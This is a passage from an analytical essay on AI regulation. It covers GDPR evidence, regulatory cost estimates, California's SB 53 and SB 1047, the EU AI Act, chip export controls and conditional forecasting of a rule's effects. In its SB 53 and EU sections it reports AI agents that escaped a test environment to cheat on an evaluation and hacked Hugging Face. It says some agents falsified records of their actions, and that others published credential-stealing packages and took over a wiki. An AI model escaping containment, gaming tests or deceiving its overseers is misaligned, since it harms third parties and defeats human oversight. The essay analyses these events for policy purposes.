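The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, which suggests the law did not only remove apps nobody wanted. The paper estimates that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps, before counting any benefit from privacy.

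The law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, so there was no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Janßen and colleagues partly dealt with this by checking Apple's store, where the number of new apps also fell by half. A change in Google's policies is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall. But the Apple data cover only new apps, so a clean-up by Google may still have been one cause of the disappearances. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the law. Apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend.

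Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology start-ups in the EU and the United States. In an early version of their study, they found that the EU had 17.6% fewer venture deals a week than it would have had without the law. They measured only the short run, and some investors may have delayed deals rather than cancelled them. Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied the outside companies that provide advertising and other services to more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these services for EU visitors, and concentration among the providers had risen by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising.

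This is the clearest evidence here that compliance costs can hurt small companies. It applies best to AI rules that cover thousands of developers. SB 53, which mainly affects a few large companies, is unlikely to have the same effect.

### Innovation and official estimates

In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French labour laws that impose many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, and their innovation rose less when demand for their exports grew. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimated that the rules cut innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

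Aghion and colleagues also found that the loss was limited to incremental innovation. Companies that expected to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to pursue major innovations. AI developers might likewise keep their models just below a compute threshold, which would be beneficial if the smaller models were safer.

Retrospective reviews compare what officials predicted for a rule with what happened. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarised nine case studies and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later estimate. Five of the eight cost predictions came from one programme of efficiency standards for household appliances, so the table also shows the results without that programme.

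| Predictions | Too high | Too low | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, all rules | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Costs, without appliances | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefits or effectiveness, all rules | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Benefits or effectiveness, without appliances | 10 | 1 | 2 |

When the appliance standards are excluded, the tendency to overestimate costs disappears, while the tendency to overestimate benefits becomes much stronger. In one of the two cases where costs were underestimated, the market price of complying with a rule on renewable fuels rose as much as 1,400% above the official estimate. Morgenstern warns that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions, and researchers chose the cases partly for their scientific interest.

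Older evidence points more clearly to overestimated costs. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that officials had overestimated total costs for 12 of 25 rules and underestimated them for 6. Costs were often lower than estimated because the rule reduced pollution by less than officials expected, which also lowered its benefits.

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 environmental rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in ways substantially different from what officials had expected. The review also mentions that advance cost estimates may be too high because industry complains loudly about low estimates and has little reason to correct high ones.

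An analyst of an AI rule should therefore be suspicious of official figures for both costs and benefits. Errors in the benefits matter more when extinction is at stake, as the earlier audit example showed. Predictions about rare catastrophes would be much harder to check, and none of these reviews tested one.

### The reference-class problem

An analyst has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count before saying how often regulation fails. This reference-class problem affects any forecast based on past frequencies. AI resembles each of the five fields in some way.

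| Similarity to AI | Field | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A complex technology that can kill people when it fails | Aviation | Certification is compatible with huge gains in safety, but inspectors need independence |
| Large benefits and a small chance of disaster | Nuclear power | A ban can push people towards something worse |
| Products that companies test before release | Drug approval | Reviews can prevent disasters, but delay also costs lives |
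| Duties to study and document risks | Environmental review | Later legislators may add favours for particular industries |
| Software that companies sell across borders | Data protection | Broad duties can drive out small products |

The choice of past cases can change which policy looks better. In the first section's invented example, licensing was better than disclosure if the chance of capture was below about 57%. Suppose an analyst finds 20 past licensing systems and judges that industry captured eight of them, or 40%, which favours licensing. A critic objects that only five of the 20 involved a fast-changing technology and a few dominant companies, and that industry captured three of those, or 60%, which favours disclosure.

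The critic's cases are more relevant, but there are too few to give a reliable rate. Three captures in five cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. For the larger group, the range is 19% to 64%, which still includes the threshold. These ranges also assume a random sample, but people tend to remember the rules that caused a scandal.

The answer also depends on the definition of failure. If any large side effect counts, failure is common, and the drug and data protection cases qualify. If a rule fails only when it increases the harm it was meant to prevent, none of the studies described here shows a clear failure. Germany's closures, for example, reduced the risk of a nuclear accident but increased deaths from a different cause. This should only slightly reassure people who fear that AI rules will backfire completely, because a rule that pushes AI development towards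 careless companies replaces one danger with another of the same kind.

Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing specific mechanisms instead of whole fields. The 737 MAX case, for example, is much more relevant to an AI law that lets developers certify themselves than to one that doesn't.

### How AI differs from aviation

Experts agree on what a plane crash is and can usually establish its cause, but they disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all. A detailed AI rule might therefore entrench the views of whichever side won a political fight. This is a reason to prefer rules that produce evidence over fixed technical standards.

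Aviation regulators also learned from a long series of accidents. With few AI accidents to study, officials are more likely to write bad rules. But companies lack the same evidence, and customers can't use accident records to choose the safer product. Both regulation and reliance on the market are therefore less trustworthy for AI than for aviation.

The rapid change in AI is a clearer reason not to copy aviation regulation. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, which makes years of certification worthwhile, but developers replace AI models within months. Slow licensing would therefore cause a longer delay relative to a model's useful life, and its standards would go out of date sooner.

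Some AI rules, however, would have to come before the first disaster, because the harm could be irreversible. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States while Boeing fixed it. Human extinction would allow no such repair. Irreversibility also makes a bad rule more dangerous, because nobody could repeal a rule that had helped to cause extinction.

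## What have the AI rules already in force done?

Rules for aircraft or medicines give only indirect evidence of how AI rules will work, but there is now direct evidence from a few AI rules. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU began enforcing its duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2026. In each case an analyst can compare what people predicted with what happened, but it is much harder to say what the rule caused.

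### Two Californian bills

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after opponents warned that it would drive developers away. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as a lighter, more flexible law that leaves companies to fill in many of the details.

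| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No duty |
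| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits, and earlier drafts would have made companies report more kinds of incident. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), adds that late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects. Late changes that suit the industry are one sign of regulatory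 capture, although legislators may also have made these changes to avoid a second veto.

Singer and Phillips-Robins predicted in October 2025 that the high bar for incident reports would save companies work but might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. The first test of this prediction came nine months later.

### The July incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to LawAI, 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

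California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also has to report a catastrophe that has happened, if the harm passes the law's threshold for casualties or damage. The break-in caused no deaths or injuries, and no damage above that threshold.

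The law's remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, came closer to applying, because some of the agents had falsified records of what they were doing. But the deception has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and LawAI points out that no developer can judge this with confidence. SB 53 also makes large developers send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. These summaries include only the assessments a company chooses to carry out, so a company that does less assessment has less to report.

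SB 53 therefore produced no report of the event, although it was the kind of event its supporters wanted governments to learn from. The public heard about it because OpenAI decided to announce it.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener now says Newsom made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. He is probably right about incident reports. SB 1047 would have required a report, even if nobody had been hurt, when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and involved, for example, a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at one hosting company did not demonstrably raise the risk of a far larger attack, but that argument would have been hard to win.

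It is less certain that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because the bill applied only to models above its computing and cost thresholds. LawAI says public information does not establish whether the internal model mainly responsible had passed the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved and might have brought the incident within the bill.

It is more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The power to shut a model down helps only if someone notices that it has escaped. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The bill's cybersecurity duties mostly aimed to keep outsiders away from the model. The bill also banned using a model that posed an unreasonable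 risk, but it exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated at the time. An annual auditor might have spotted the weak test environment, or might have checked only that the company was following its own plan.

All this assumes that OpenAI would have run the same tests under SB 1047. The bill's higher penalties and duty of reasonable care might have led it to build a better test environment, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

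### Promises, penalties and a lawsuit

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give every new model a risk tier in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the documents that accompanied the models OpenAI had released since May.

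OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had put its new model GPT-6 Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control, which had just happened at Hugging Face.

If the allegation is correct, SB 53 allows the state to punish what would otherwise have been a broken voluntary promise. But three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is too little to influence a company of its size. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in future, because they can be punished for breaking the promises they make.

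OpenAI had meanwhile asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and demand better cybersecurity throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One technology executive suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, the request is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because SB 53's main duties do not apply to small companies and independent lawyers at LawAI also want a wider reporting duty.

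In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate protection. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

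The complaint relies on two much older parts of Californian law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community. A breach of another statute can support an unfair-competition claim, so SB 53 could still be relevant. Even so, the suit gives some support to Rinehart's argument that existing law already applies to AI companies.

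It also shows the limits of existing law. Bonta acted only after the break-in, and he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. But OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the state learned about most of these events from an investigation into one of them rather than from its reporting law.

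### What followed in California and elsewhere

In September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed officials to study a wider definition of reportable incidents, independent verifiers inside AI labs and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the kill switch revived an idea from the bill he had vetoed. Shortly before the order, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of state laws up to June 2026, had found that the kill switch no longer had much support.

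The resulting recommendations went further than SB 1047 in some respects. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline safety standards and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom leaves office soon, but *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) quotes his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promising to put independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law.

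SB 53 has not so far used up the political support for a strong law in California, though some people had feared that a weak law would. But the July incident probably did more than SB 53 to change the politics, so California's experience doesn't show that weak laws generally lead to strong ones.

Other states have stayed close to the Californian model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition, but Illinois's SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory. A comparison of the laws by KPMG, a consultancy, lists much the same reportable incidents as SB 53, and includes the theft of model weights only where it leads to death or injury. States that copied this definition have the same gap that left the July incident outside the reporting requirement.

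Two think tanks have recently assessed these laws. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents and must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several contributors to the Carnegie paper have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, which readers may want to consider. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which is usually wary of regulation, also considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This agreement is encouraging, but it mostly concerns the laws' design, and neither assessment measures how much the laws have improved safety.

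### What can SB 53 take credit for?

SB 53 made OpenAI's safety promises binding, which gave the Midas Project something to check. It may also have improved companies' internal assessments in ways that outsiders can't see. It has not caused any obvious exodus of companies from California, which is still home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to Newsom's September order. But this does not show that the opponents of SB 1047 were wrong, because SB 53 requires much less of companies.

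Even the binding promises are hard to attribute to California alone. OpenAI's framework uses the same four risk categories as the EU's code of practice for AI models, and one of them, harmful manipulation, is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks. OpenAI has described the framework as a way to show how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI probably wrote one document for several regulators, and might have published most of it even if California had passed no law. Comparing California with other states doesn't isolate the law's effect, because companies generally develop the same models for customers in every state.

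Counting catastrophes would be no better, because an analyst could learn almost nothing about whether SB 53 worked from five years without one. Suppose the law halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance of five years without one would then be 95%, compared with 90% if the law had no effect.

Less serious events are more informative because they are more common, but a reporting law also affects how many of them people hear about. A rise in reports could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. When the reporting threshold is as high as SB 53's, incidents may also happen without being reported.

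### The EU AI Act

Neither of the two sets of predictions in the dispute over the EU AI Act's compliance costs has been properly tested. Mueller's figure was for costs by 2025, when the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. More importantly, the Commission's 2021 impact assessment left out the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the law that matters most for catastrophic risk, because legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

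Those rules have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. Many companies, including OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

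Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, hundreds of times what OpenAI would owe for three violations in California. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the EU could fine a company for giving incomplete information as well as for breaking the main duties.

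OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission's AI Office. LawAI argues that it was far from clear that EU law required this, so the report may be less of a success for the EU than it looks. Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI products and never adapted it to the models those products are built on. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might fit the break-in, and lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects.

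The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their examples include a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach can count whether the model causes it or is its target. The code of practice supports this reading. However, neither document binds the courts, and a company that hadn't signed the code could insist on the narrower definition.

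Another difficulty was that the Act mainly applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a better reason to say that the Act applied. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The duty might not apply at all to a future incident that involves only internal models.

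OpenAI's record of reporting other incidents is mixed. It did not report that in May 2026 its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It did report that agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, mostly unnoticed. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, although the Act requires companies to report without undue delay. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and a reporting law can do little about events that the company hasn't noticed.

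So the Act has probably given European regulators some information that Californian regulators had no right to demand. How much the Act added is unclear, because OpenAI also announced the Hugging Face break-in and might have briefed regulators without the Act.

No one has yet measured the AI Act's effect on model releases well. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU almost four months after its American launch in 2023, and Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024. Both happened before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and the main obstacle was data protection law, though critics of European regulation often cite such cases. To estimate the AI Act's effect, an analyst would have to separate it from the effects of data protection and competition law, and from companies' ordinary reasons for launching at home first.

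The EU AI Act's effect on safety practice is just as uncertain. Twenty leading companies had already promised in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies also had years to adapt in advance, so comparing their behaviour just before and just after that date would probably underestimate the Act's effect. Another possible comparison is between Meta, which declined to sign the Act's code of practice in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which agreed to sign. But Meta is still subject to the Act, and it may have differed from the others before it refused.

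### Chip export controls

The American export controls have been in force longest and have had the most visible effects. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Supporters predicted that Chinese AI would fall behind, while critics predicted that China would evade the controls and build its own chips, leaving American companies with fewer customers.

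Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leading American ones. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public models of any kind. The two estimates use different tests and compare different groups of models, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed.

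The controls may have worked even if the gap is small. Suppose that each year the computing used for leading models grows fourfold and better methods triple what a given amount of computing can achieve. Progress is then equivalent to a twelvefold increase in computing every year. If the controls left a Chinese company with a quarter of its American rivals' computing, and its methods were equally good, it would be less than seven months behind. That delay could matter a great deal if takeoff is fast, but much less if takeoff takes a decade.

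DeepSeek's experience suggests that the chip controls do slow Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, run into technical problems and gone back to training on Nvidia chips. Neither report shows how long the delay was. The shortage of chips may also have led DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which would offset some of the delay.

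Evasion of the controls has been substantial. DeepSeek trained its best-known early model on chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limit. Those chips were legal to sell until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. Smuggling continued after that. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to work out how well the controls restrict computing.

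Domestic chipmaking has so far replaced only a small part of what China lost. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Some of Huawei's chips also relied on components made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had unwittingly made more than two million of these components for front companies supplying Huawei.

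The critics may still be right in the longer run, since the controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. But the Chinese government was already spending heavily on its chip industry by 2015, so the controls can't be the only cause of the industry's growth. In 2025 the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the US would have allowed them to buy, so Chinese policy caused some of Nvidia's lost sales in China.

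American policy has also changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and agreed in December to license a much more powerful one, the H200. An analyst who compares China before and after "the controls" is therefore studying a series of different rules, and has no similar country without controls to compare it with. Chinese companies may also have narrowed the gap by training on the answers of American models, which chip controls don't prevent.

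Slower progress in China makes a catastrophe less likely if it gives careful American developers time to test their models, but it could make one more likely if it deepens mistrust between the two governments and rules out an agreement to slow down. Even accurate measurements of chips and test scores can't settle whether the slowdown improves safety.

Until recently, Chinese companies could also use data centres in other countries to rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Moonshot has an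 interest in how Washington sees the rule, so its estimate may be biased, but it is specific enough for anyone to check against Moonshot's actual releases by the end of 2027.

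## Can the effect of a rule be forecast before it passes?

Moonshot's estimate of its own delay is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability or size of an outcome if a stated event occurs. Before they vote, legislators would like similar forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe if a bill passes and if it fails. In the earlier examples, these numbers had to be invented.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would raise or lower that chance. RAND therefore wants forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic policies.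 It expects senior officials will have to organise this work, because it rarely happens otherwise.

### Attempts so far

In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and specialists. Participants forecast whether AI agents would repeatedly improve the software that runs them, with and without a rule to stop language models from calling themselves through their own programming interfaces. The median forecast was 90% without the rule, 67% with it, and 60% with both the rule and a ban on open release of powerful models. On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two unusual participants could have changed these figures a lot.

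The workshop also gave a 15% chance that the United States would require reports on large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023, though President Trump cancelled the order in 2025. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

A larger study comes closer to what a legislature needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answers were:

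| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. But the 0.4% is for all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the screening law would achieve by itself.

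Other surveys use conditions that are not policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A law that slowed AI down would not necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because the risk also depends on why progress is slow. If the research is hard, nobody can build dangerous systems soon, but if only a law is holding developers back, a rival or a later government could quickly undo the delay.

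### When a helpful rule looks harmful

The same mistake is possible even when a forecast is conditional on a specific law passing. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Without a rule, the chance of a catastrophe is 30% in a dangerous world and 2% in a safe one, and the rule would cut either figure by a third. Legislators can partly tell which world they are in, so they pass the rule in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones.

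| | Rule passes | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the world is dangerous | 80% | 20% |
| Risk if the world is dangerous | 20% | 30% |
| Risk if the world is safe | 1.3% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 16.3% | 7.6% |

Imposing the rule in every world would cut the average risk from 16% to 10.7%. Yet perfect forecasters would put the risk at about 16% if the rule passes and 8% if it fails, which a careless reader would take to mean that the rule doubles the risk. The forecasts are correct, but they combine the rule's effect with what we can infer about the world from its passing. The rule looks harmful once it passes in more than about 61% of dangerous worlds and less than 39% of safe ones, so legislators don't need to be very perceptive for this to happen.

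Confounding affects every prediction market in which people bet on an outcome and get their money back unless a stated event occurs. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives the example of a 2022 market on nuclear war, which implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Some of that gap could come from the danger of the zone itself, and some from what declaring one would reveal about how aggressive NATO's leaders were.

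Forecasts from the Metaculus workshop are evidence that AI rules have this problem. Participants put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if not. Someone who learned only that the limits had passed should therefore have tripled their odds that such a catastrophe had happened, even if the limits were harmless.

Confounding can also make a rule look more effective than it is. If competent governments are more likely to pass an audit law, and also handle AI better in other ways, the risk will look lower where the law passes even if the audits achieve nothing.

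The economist Robin Hanson has proposed letting conditional markets choose policies, a system called futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that these markets can favour the worse policy even when their choice is followed. In one example, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The coin with the higher price gets tossed, and people who bet on the other get their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B, because if other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the traders will get their money back. For the same reason, a market might favour an AI rule that would either work brilliantly or fail completely over a slightly better, more predictable one.

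One commenter replied that this reasoning fails when a trader's own bid might decide which coin gets tossed, so the market might still pick the best option. The commenter accepted, though, that prices for unlikely options can be wrong. Many AI bills are unlikely to pass, so a market could badly misjudge their effects even if it would eventually choose well between them.

### Ways to separate the rule from the danger

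Confounding disappears if chance decides whether the rule passes. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, a coin toss decides and the bets count. Forecasters in the example above would then give the right figures, 10.7% with the rule and 16% without it. No legislature will decide a licensing law by coin toss, but an agency could choose at random which AI models to inspect first. Even that would produce little evidence in the short term, because only about five to eight companies face SB 53's full duties.

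Hanson suggests bets that count only if a vote is nearly tied, because luck largely decides such votes. Such bets would not have counted in the Senate's vote on the freeze on state AI laws, which was 99 to 1. A narrow result can also have effects of its own, because opponents may fight harder to repeal a law that passed by one vote.

Careful timing solves part of the problem. If forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe over the next decade, assuming a rule passes next month, then catastrophes after the vote can't have caused the rule to pass. But this doesn't help in the example, where the world is already dangerous before the vote.

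Forecasters could also give separate answers for dangerous and safe worlds. In the example, they would forecast that the rule cuts the risk from 30% to 20% in a dangerous world and from 2% to 1.3% in a safe one. The epidemic study did something like this by specifying what AI could do and then asking about safeguards. For most AI rules, forecasters would need an observable sign of danger, such as the results of a particular test. Dynomight dislikes this method because the question has to account for everything that could cause both the rule and the catastrophe, which is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

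### One step at a time

A more practical approach is to forecast each step by which a rule is supposed to work. Suppose auditors would find 60% of dangerous models, companies would fix or withhold 80% of those, and in 70% of these cases no other developer would release something equally dangerous. Audits would then prevent about 34% (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7) of the disasters that dangerous models would otherwise cause. An agency could check the first figure by planting known flaws in models and counting how many the auditors find. Company records would give some evidence about the second. The third depends on what rivals do and is much harder to test. The method also leaves out any harm that nobody thought to include.

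The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find useful intermediate questions about AI. It gathered 75 from 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The questions are about steps towards a catastrophe, but an analyst could look for questions whose answers a rule would affect.

A rule to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons can reduce risk only if AI would have helped them. Parry, Williams and colleagues studied how well people can forecast this kind of help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while the others also had language models from mid-2025.

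| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial found no evidence that AI helped. That result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, but it shows how far experts can be wrong about a single step, even in their own field.

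The result only slightly changed the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their forecasts. They thought the risk would roughly double if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. A legislator therefore couldn't assume that a rule removing all of AI's help in the laboratory would reduce the risk of an outbreak by the same proportion as novices' chance of success.

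### Why sceptics and worriers stay apart

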